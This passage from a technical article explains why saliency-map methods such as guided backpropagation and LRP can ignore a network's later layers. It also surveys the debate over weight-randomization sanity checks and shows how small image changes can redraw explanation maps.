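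| Method | Average signal from above | Average of the filters it uses | Map in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Zero | Multiple of the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet, no max-pooling | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Multiple of the patch | The image |

The last step of the proof also assumes that all patches have the same length, which isn't true of real photographs. Without that assumption, each patch enters the map scaled to a standard length, so a dim patch contributes as much as a bright one. The map is still a picture of the input, but with its local contrast evened out.

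Small filters help to make the pictures clear, because the number of filters required grows with filter size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand would keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random network with 256 convolutional filters produced a recognisable image of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even 70,000 hidden units, on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, did worse than 64 convolutional filters. Depth makes little difference, because the signals that reach the first layer of a deep random network are still approximately Gaussian with mean zero.

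Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. The switches usually send each signal back to a unit that fired, so they have a similar effect to the mask that DeconvNet lacks. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable image. The switches are an imperfect substitute for the mask because a window can contain several units that fired, or none. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures. The need for max-pooling is also consistent with DeconvNet's failure on the network of Springenberg and colleagues, which had no max-pooling.

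Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found by experiment that removing negative signals brings out the edges. They built eight versions of the backward pass by combining different rules for ReLUs and max-pooling. The versions that removed negative signals recovered the object's outlines even without the switches.

### What training changes

The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose filters are far from random. Nie and colleagues argue less formally that guided backpropagation recovers part of the image in these networks. Trained filters respond to a limited range of patterns, so patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. For instance, many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of clear sky disappears at that layer. Later convolutional layers remove more patches.

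To explain why the chosen class hardly matters, they examined the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The weight histograms of two randomly chosen units looked almost the same, so they inferred that all units in the layer send back nearly the same picture, and that any positive mixture of them does too. This inference is weaker than the theorem, because two units with identical histograms can still have their large weights on different inputs.

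The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and kept random weights in the layers above it. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional blocks had their trained weights, loading the fully connected layers too barely changed the map. They then randomized one layer at a time. Randomizing the first layer blurred the map, while randomizing a layer in the last convolutional block left it clean and free of background. This matches the corrected result of the weight randomization test.

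They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. This is expected if these methods mostly redraw the image, because the image had barely changed.

A partial copy of the photograph can still help find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, as the starting point for a segmentation program on 4,276 photographs. The overlap between the program's result and the object's true outline was 57.1 percent with the plain gradient, 55.6 percent with the guided rule and 48.3 percent with DeconvNet. A fixed blob, the same for every photograph, reached 46.3 percent. Most of the photographs showed one main object, so the maps could do well without distinguishing one class from another.

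### Why later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues identified a different cause for methods that pass back only positive contributions. The simplest example is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Suppose that unit j has received a score rⱼ. It divides this score among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions to it:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wₖⱼhₖ)⁺ ] · rⱼ.

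Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and the superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule.

Each layer thus multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of this kind converges to a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix turns any scores into a multiple of that vector, so the later layers can change only the overall strength or sign of the map.

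A small matrix shows how fast this can happen:

A = (1/3) · (2 1; 1 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its columns are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the cosine of the angle between them is 4/5 = 0.8. The square of A is (1/9) · (5 4; 4 5), with a cosine of 40/41, or about 0.976. The fourth power is (1/81) · (41 40; 40 41), with a cosine of about 0.9997. Suppose that one class starts the backward pass with the scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), which still differ clearly. After four layers they are (0.506, 0.494) and (0.494, 0.506).

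Each new column is a positive mixture of the previous columns, so it lies in the cone between them, and the cone narrows with every multiplication. Negative entries can widen it again. For example, if every second layer used B = (1/3) · (2 −1; −1 2) instead of A, each pair of layers would multiply to one third of the identity matrix, and the columns would be at right angles after every pair, however deep the network.

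The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. The identity matrix is an exception, since multiplying by it never narrows the cone. The theorem also concerns infinitely long products, whereas VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. However, in a simulation with non-negative random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the product converged to within numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because they mix only neighbouring positions.

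To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores at a high layer with two random vectors, passed both down, and computed the cosine between them at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the lower layers have erased the difference. They repeated this for five random vectors on each of 200 images. Some versions of LRP also subtract negative contributions, weighting the positive part by α and the negative part by β.

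| Method | What it passes back | Result on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | True gradient, both signs | No convergence |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | Positive contributions only | Converged very fast |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Mostly positive contributions | Converged |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Both, in similar strength | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Weights multiplied by estimated signal directions | Converged more slowly |
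| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | Positive signals only | Converged |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative scores that affect each other | No convergence |

The methods that converged fully reached a cosine of at least 0.99. For one photograph, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Their total absolute difference after rescaling was 0.000371.

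DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it keeps separate positive and negative scores and lets each contribute to the other through the negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the two sets of scores formed separate chains and the method converged, as the theory predicts. This experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem alone because it shows that changing the suspected cause changes the result.

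The theorem does not apply directly to guided backpropagation, whose layers still contain negative weights. Sixt and colleagues describe its extra ReLU as a different kind of failure and cite the image recovery result to explain it. For PatternAttribution, they have measurements and a partial argument but no proof.

Some repairs hide the problem without removing it. One version of LRP uses a gradient-like rule in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in the convolutional ones. Its map on VGG-16 changes when the weights are randomized, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change is mainly in the brightness of whole regions, while the detail inside them stays fixed. They also note that insensitivity to later layers might do little harm in some uses, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be enough and the image contains little conflicting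 evidence.

### Do the maps show what information the network uses?

Guided backpropagation and LRP produce similar pictures, but image recovery covers only the first and the rank-one theorem only the second. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both. It defines alignment as the cosine between a map and the input image, and shows that both methods belong to a class of rules that filter out negative terms during the backward pass. This filtering makes the signal agree more closely with the activations of the layer it passes through.

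Zheng and colleagues' first theorem extends the image recovery result to this whole class and replaces Gaussian weights with a weaker condition, that the random filters favour no direction. Their second theorem shows that if the filters have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, a signal that matches a layer's activations perfectly gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal does. They conclude that alignment at the top of a network improves alignment further down. The theorem compares only perfectly aligned signals and random ones, so the evidence for partial alignment comes from experiments. In VGG-16, alignment rose as they applied the filtering rules to more layers, and it was much higher with random weights than with trained ones.

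Another experiment has been presented as evidence against the rank-one account. Most of the weights were set to zero instead of being randomized, keeping only 0.25 percent of the input neurons in a linear layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, which shows that these methods are sensitive to at least some changes in the upper layers. But this does not refute the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, because the theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce such matrices.

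Zheng and colleagues also defend the maps, arguing that they show the input information the network uses to decide. In their view, critics are wrong to expect a score for each pixel's importance. The behaviour of random networks fits part of this reading. A network with random filters discards little of the photograph, and its map shows nearly all of it, whereas a trained network discards the leaves and branches behind a bird, and they vanish from its map. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations of different layers and found that colour is lost in the lower layers and background in the higher ones.

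Information can reach the top of a network without affecting the decision. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the outlines of both animals may pass through the convolutional layers, and a guided backpropagation map for "cat" can then show both. Randomizing the last layer makes the decision arbitrary but leaves the map unchanged. The map is therefore better evidence of what information is available to the last layers than of how they use it. It could help someone check whether a network has lost a detail early on, but it cannot show why the network classified the photograph as "cat" rather than "dog".

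Zheng and colleagues tried to link guided backpropagation maps to a classifier's decisions by feeding each map back into the classifier as an image. Their network had 92.47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. It was more often right about images whose maps produced a response close to the original than about those whose maps produced a very different one, so the procedure may help to flag unreliable predictions. But a guided backpropagation map looks like a drawing of the object, and a classifier may recognise a drawing without having relied on those lines in the photograph. A fairer test would compare the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, fed into the classifier in the same way.

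## Were the randomization tests themselves sound?

The premise of the weight randomization test is that a saliency map should depend on the network it explains. Anyone who runs the test must choose which scores to compare, which images to use and which layers to randomize first. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups argued that these choices had produced some of the reported failures, though they all accepted the premise.

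### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. They examined only integrated gradients on MNIST, where the rank correlation between the two networks' maps had stayed close to 1. They attributed this to the analysis dropping the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero for any network.

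Because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation in a large map is about

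3p / (3p + (1 − p)²),

which is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the average correlation over 50 images fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It stayed there because both maps still contained the image as a factor. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image gave almost the same value, 0.424, when the signs were removed. When the signs were kept, the original measure fell to 0.0. In signed pictures, parts of a handwritten eight flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the scores also moved towards zero, which rescaling each map had hidden.

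In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and unsigned correlations, and the signed correlations for integrated gradients also fell to zero. That settles the dispute about rank correlation, but the pictures resemble each other for other reasons too. The SSIM and HOG comparisons on ImageNet used signed maps and still showed a resemblance. Shared zeros probably don't explain it either, because few pixels in an ordinary photograph are exactly black. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that researchers needed to study how viewers interpret the pictures. They did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

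In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues blamed the multiplier and measured its effect by removing it. On an Inception network, SSIM after randomization was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards. But removing it also removes completeness, because the scores no longer add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline.

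They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Randomization changed the integrated gradients maps with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity between the maps before and after was close to zero. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients scores every number in the list. The researchers added up these scores to get one per word, so positive and negative scores cancelled and no outline of the input remained. Their samples were small, with ten inputs and ten randomizations per layer, but the results show that one method can behave differently on images and text. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

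### One centred object per image

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct saliency map for a trained network marks that digit, and the map for a random network that responds to edges may mark it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similarity between two such maps is not evidence about the saliency method. ImageNet has a milder version of this problem because many of its photographs show one centred object.

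They expressed the argument as a causal diagram with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the resulting map S. Arrows run from X and M to S, because the map depends on both. Arrows also run from T to M, because the trained network learned from the task, and from T to X, because the task supplies the images. The task is therefore a common cause of the network and the image, which opens an indirect path from M to S through T and X. To correct for this, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

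Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. If Λ(x) is zero, the choice of network has no effect on the map.

For a second task on MNIST, they deleted the bottom half of each image with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect whether it was missing. If the two tasks are equally likely, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the half-digit task with probability 1/3, because the half-digit task leaves only half its images intact. For the digit classifier, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map as for a random network, so the first term is close to zero. For the half-digit network, the map clearly differs from the random network's, so the sum is not zero and guided backpropagation passes the test.

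This standard is lenient, because a method can pass by reacting to the weights on a single task. The diagram is also weaker evidence of confounding than it appears, because Adebayo and colleagues computed both maps for the same image, and fixing the image closes the path through X. The diagram does show that the size of the effect varies with the task, so results from two or three familiar datasets may not generalise.

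The other experiments used images with several objects. In one, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify what had been added, if anything, and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 percent test accuracy. In their published examples, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

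They also paired small photographs from two groups of five ImageNet classes. The first group included espresso and banana, and the second included baboon and payphone. Each pair had one photograph from each group, in random positions, and only the one from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on the pairs until it was right about 77 percent of the time. For an espresso next to a baboon, the maps from both methods then marked only the espresso. With a ResNet18 with random weights, or a pretrained one without fine-tuning, the maps marked both photographs.

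The researchers designed the tasks, so they knew which object a correct map should mark. They present only example maps, without similarity scores, but these maps show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

This result is compatible with guided backpropagation's failure in the cascade. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, whose lower layers could also differ. A network that only has to classify the added shape can learn early filters that discard the digit, and guided backpropagation shows what those filters discard. Yona and Greenfeld did not test the condition in which guided backpropagation had failed, where the trained lower layers are kept and only the top is randomized. They still wrote that nobody should use a saliency method for debugging if its maps are independent of the model. They concluded that the test may be too weak to justify preferring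 the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a disagreement between two tests. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation did worse in the weight-randomization test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The other test, occlusion, covers the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the class score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better on it than those three methods. The results were averages over 1,000 photographs.

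Five of the six authors had helped to introduce LRP in 2015, and earlier randomization tests had ranked most versions of it low. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but their central theorem about SSIM is short enough to check by hand. For one window in two maps A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is the mean of the scores in the window, σ² is their variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when σ_AB = 0. It is then at most

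C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Suppose both means are 0, both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 have an SSIM of 1.01/2.01, or about 0.50. Two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM of about 0.005. Since low similarity counts as good in this test, a method that outputs pure noise gets the best possible result. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

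Noise can also let a method pass a randomization test it should fail. Suppose a method draws the same picture for every network and adds noise that depends on the weights and has nine times the picture's variance. The correlation between its maps for two networks would be only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The gradients of deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage over smoother methods in these tests. Randomization may add to this effect. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that random weights make gradients noisier, which also makes the numerical approximation behind integrated gradients less accurate.

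However, the plain gradient always gives the same map for the same network and image, so a different map after randomization does show that the weights matter. Noise also cannot explain why Grad-CAM passed, since its maps are smooth. The theorem does undermine ranking methods by how far their similarity falls. Binder and colleagues concluded that the similarity score can support a yes-or-no answer about whether randomization has an effect, but cannot be used to choose between two methods that both pass. In the conference version of their paper, they added that someone who tunes a saliency method to score well on the test might end up choosing a noisier one.

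### What remains when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also questioned how much a correct map should change. When only the top layers are random, the network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization.

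To illustrate this, they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest five times and computed LRP maps each time. The surface of a lake and a stretch of grass scored low in all of the maps, while the outline of a fish and the contours of a hand remained visible. Maps of the total activity at layer 12 showed much the same pattern.

Regions with strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Consider one unit above the trained layers, with new weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Divide its inputs into n_L large activations and n_S small ones, where every large activation is at least K times every small one. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

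1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L)).

With groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3 percent. It rises to 25 percent when small activations outnumber large ones 100 to 1, so the result depends on large activations not being too rare.

To extend their argument from activations to maps, Binder and colleagues needed to show that if one input makes a larger positive contribution to a unit than another, its score is at least as large in absolute value. They proved this for gradient times input and some versions of LRP. It does not hold for the plain gradient, which scores an input by its weight regardless of its activation. Their argument also concerns the size of scores more than their sign, and they agreed with Sundararajan and Taly that the test should keep signs.

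Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, leave even more of the network intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values. The network's behaviour had changed little, so a faithful map should have changed little too. This is a good objection to randomizing one inner layer at a time, but it has less force against the cascade, which starts with the output layer. No skip connection bypasses that layer, and randomizing it makes the logits meaningless.

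Preserved activations can justify some similarity between the maps before and after randomization, but not identical maps. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals may still produce strong activations when the top layer is random, so the map should still give the background a low score. But the relative scores of the two animals, or their signs, should change. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same. Even in a trained network, it barely differed between classes.

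The occlusion results do not remove this problem. If a photograph shows one object, covering it will usually lower the correct class's score, even if the map used to locate it would look the same for any other class. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect criterion because it creates implausible images and the result depends on what fills the covered regions.

### Two revised tests

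*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced two new versions of the test in response to these criticisms. Two of its four authors had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

The smooth version reduces noise before comparing maps. Like SmoothGrad, it averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, for both the trained and the randomized network. Hedström and colleagues used 50 copies and randomized the layers from the bottom up to avoid preserving strong activations. Averaging considerably raised the SSIM of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which made them look worse, and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore contributed to the gap, but most of the gap remained.

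The efficient version does not compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity of the trained network's map e and the fully random network's map ê, and reports the relative increase:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. For example, if a trained network's map has 70 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and q is 0.47. A positive q counts as a good result, because a random network's map should contain less structure than a trained network's.

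Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the original result. No method ranked first on all four combinations of network and dataset. A control that assigned random scores usually ranked low, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

The new ranking is hard to interpret because a histogram discards pixel positions. Shuffling every pixel in a map would leave its entropy unchanged, so a map could change completely and score zero. If a method's maps are already noisy for a trained network, their entropy can also rise only a little. Guided backpropagation has an advantage that may be unrelated to the network's decision. Its map shows more of the photograph for a random network than for a trained one, so the map's entropy can increase even though the last layers have no influence on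 it.

Hedström and colleagues also tested how reliable the three tests were. A reliable test's results should stay stable under slight disturbances to the images or weights and change under severe ones. One of the new versions scored best in all 16 comparisons, the efficient one in nine and the smooth one in seven. But the best scores were only 0.55 to 0.74, out of a perfect 1, and many of the differences in score were small compared with the variation between runs.

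All the saliency methods changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that they all pass the yes-or-no test. For guided backpropagation, this agrees with the corrected result of Adebayo and colleagues. Randomizing from the bottom up, or all layers at once, avoids the problem of preserved activations but cannot show whether a map depends specifically on the upper layers.

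### The test in 2026

Researchers still use the randomization test, sometimes to decide how far to trust their other results. *FedXCrop*, a crop-disease study, found that SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in about 62 percent of images, compared with 32 percent for Grad-CAM and about 16 percent by chance. But SmoothGrad did worse on the randomization test. When the researchers randomized the classifier's top layer and last block of filters, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. They concluded that SmoothGrad's maps partly reflect the structure of the image. Because diseased spots have strong contrast, the maps could highlight them without showing what the classifier had used.

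Several of the earlier objections apply to this comparison. The SmoothGrad maps used absolute gradients, and averaging over noisy copies removes some of the noise that would otherwise lower the correlation. The test images came from only four apple classes, in a dataset of photographs that each show a leaf on a uniform background. The result justifies caution about SmoothGrad on this classifier but is weak evidence about SmoothGrad in general.

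*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows how much the similarity measure matters. Its small medical image classifier computes evidence for each class in every patch of the image, and these values form the map without any gradient. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which suggests that the map failed the test. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

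Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are positive and fairly even. The maps (5, 4, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine of 62/66, or about 0.94, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. Angelakis therefore judged cosine alone unreliable for such smooth maps. The check covered only four images from each of seven datasets.

*Playing the network backward* proposes comparing the backward calculations rather than the maps they produce. It represents each calculation as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance can distinguish a trained network from a randomized one even when their maps look alike. That could help researchers find where a method loses information, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the map, where the difference doesn't appear.

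### What a pass or a fail can justify

Passing a randomization test shows that at least some of the randomized weights affect the map in a way the chosen measure can detect. It does not show that the map is correct, and a lower similarity score does not make one method better than another. A pass after randomizing the whole network is especially limited evidence, because the lower layers alone could have caused the change.

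Failing a randomization test can justify a stronger conclusion if researchers rule out other explanations for the similarity between the maps. They need to confirm that randomization changed the output being explained, compare signed scores, and use a measure that is sensitive to where the important pixels are. For methods that multiply by the image, they should repeat the comparison without the multiplier. A photograph with two objects is more informative than one with a single centred object because the maps for the two classes should differ. If the map still does not change under randomization, it cannot explain what the randomized layers contribute to the decision, though it may show what information reaches them.

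## Why can a tiny change to an image redraw its map?

While the randomization tests change only the network, other researchers changed only the image, by amounts too small for a person to notice. The prediction stayed the same, but the map often changed greatly.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. Its output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point, where only x₁ affects the output, and (0, 1) at the second, where only x₂ does. Changing each input by 0.01 therefore moves all the importance from x₁ to x₂.

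ReLU networks contain many such switches, since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Replacing the maximum with a smooth function, log(exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)), removes the switch. The gradient is then about (0.5025, 0.4975) at one point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the other, so the two maps nearly agree. But this changes the function. Its output at these points is now about 1.70, and it depends almost equally on both inputs, whereas the maximum depends on only one.

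### Small changes to photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if two images that look the same and get the same label can have substantially different maps. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They computed the plain gradient map, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for each photograph before and after changing it.

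As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That overlap is still well above chance. A photograph of the usual size for such networks has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000. The researchers also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local patches.

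Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect. Some lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Others moved the map's centre of mass, which produced the most visible difference. In one example, the highest scores moved from a truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the photograph as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but these changes still affected its maps.

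Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the new map can be almost any picture. They paired random ImageNet photographs and altered one of each pair until its map resembled the other's. In one pair, a dog ended up with the map of a cat. They also altered an image so that its map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated". They tested the paired manipulation on 100 images with each of six methods on VGG-16: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output vector was about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

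The list includes guided backpropagation. Its map had barely changed when Nie and colleagues altered an image of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby. But they designed the alteration to change the predicted class, so their result did not show that the map would withstand an alteration designed to change the map.

### Second derivatives and the number of pixels

The gradient changes from place to place at a rate given by the second derivatives. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score S, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by approximately

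∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ.

In a linear model H is zero and the map is the same for every image. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore consider the simplest nonlinear model, S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. Its gradient is g′(w·x)·w, and the relative change in each feature's score is

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

Suppose each input can change by at most ε. The product w·δ is largest when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d weights of equal size and a weight vector of length 1, this is ε√d. With ε = 0.004, about one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 1, the product is 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers and 1.55 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528, so individually invisible changes add up to more in the larger image. Consistent with this, the CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than the ImageNet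 maps.

In this model, the contributions of random noise mostly cancel, so the typical size of w·δ is only ε, however many pixels there are. This helps explain why designed changes had a much larger effect than random ones.

The one-unit model cannot explain a redrawn map, though, because every feature's score changes by the same factor and the map looks the same once software rescales it. A redrawn map requires at least two units with different weights, whose shares in the gradient can shift, as the shares of x₁ and x₂ do in the maximum. The one-unit model also cannot explain why the prediction stays the same, since the direction that changes the model's gradient fastest also changes the model's score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these two directions differ in a two-layer network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the directions to be nearly perpendicular, so the map can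 change without changing the prediction.

### The surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All images that receive the same score for the predicted class form a surface in the space of images. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to this surface. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there.

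The "surface" where max(x₁, x₂) equals 1.01 is a line with a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01). The gradient turns by 90 degrees between the points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which lie on either side of the corner. A ReLU network's surface also consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

To get a finite bound, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

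which rounds off the kink. A large β gives a function very close to the ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. Let n(p) be the gradient at the point p, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby points p and q on the same surface, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between p and q, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The proof assumes that the gradient does not come too close to zero. For comparison, a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and moving a distance s along it turns the perpendicular by an angle of s/r.

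In the two-input example, softplus with β = 1 turns the maximum into the smooth function above. The strongest curvature is about 0.71 and the two points are about 0.014 apart, so the bound is 0.010, which equals the actual difference between the rescaled gradients. With β = 1,000 the bound exceeds 10, so it restricts nothing, because two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2.

The bound also shows how two images that look alike can have very different maps even on a gently curved surface, because the path between them along the surface can be much longer than the straight line. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it is probably loose for a deep network because C contains products of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices. The theorem covers only the rescaled plain gradient. For LRP and the other propagation methods, the evidence that curvature matters comes from experiments.

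### Smoothing as a defence

Because a smaller β gives a smaller bound, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1. The original network still makes the prediction. On manipulated images, lowering β gradually restored the original map for all six methods. Even when they designed changes specifically to alter the smoothed maps, those maps were much harder to manipulate than the ordinary ones.

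SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a network with a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noisy inputs gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks, the two techniques only give similar-looking maps. The softplus version needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

In later work, smoothing appears to protect maps only partially. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, tested SmoothGrad and two related techniques on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With an ordinarily trained network, even small, deliberately designed changes to the image still disturbed the maps.

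Smoothing can also make a map less faithful. Dombrowski and colleagues note that as β falls, the plain gradient map comes to resemble those of guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. Guided backpropagation and common versions of LRP had failed the weight randomization test. The resemblance is a reason to run that test on smoothed gradients, though it doesn't show that they would fail. Stability alone is little evidence that a map is faithful, because an edge detector's output is also stable even though it doesn't depend on the model.

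### Is the map at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of these maps to the network, not to the method, which they write is "doing what it is supposed to do". The plain gradient measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at one particular input. The changed image is a different input, and the network's sensitivity there really is different.

This is right for the plain gradient. In the two-input example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct, so a method that gave the same answer at both points would be wrong about at least one. The argument does not apply to guided backpropagation or LRP, because their values are not rates of change of the output.

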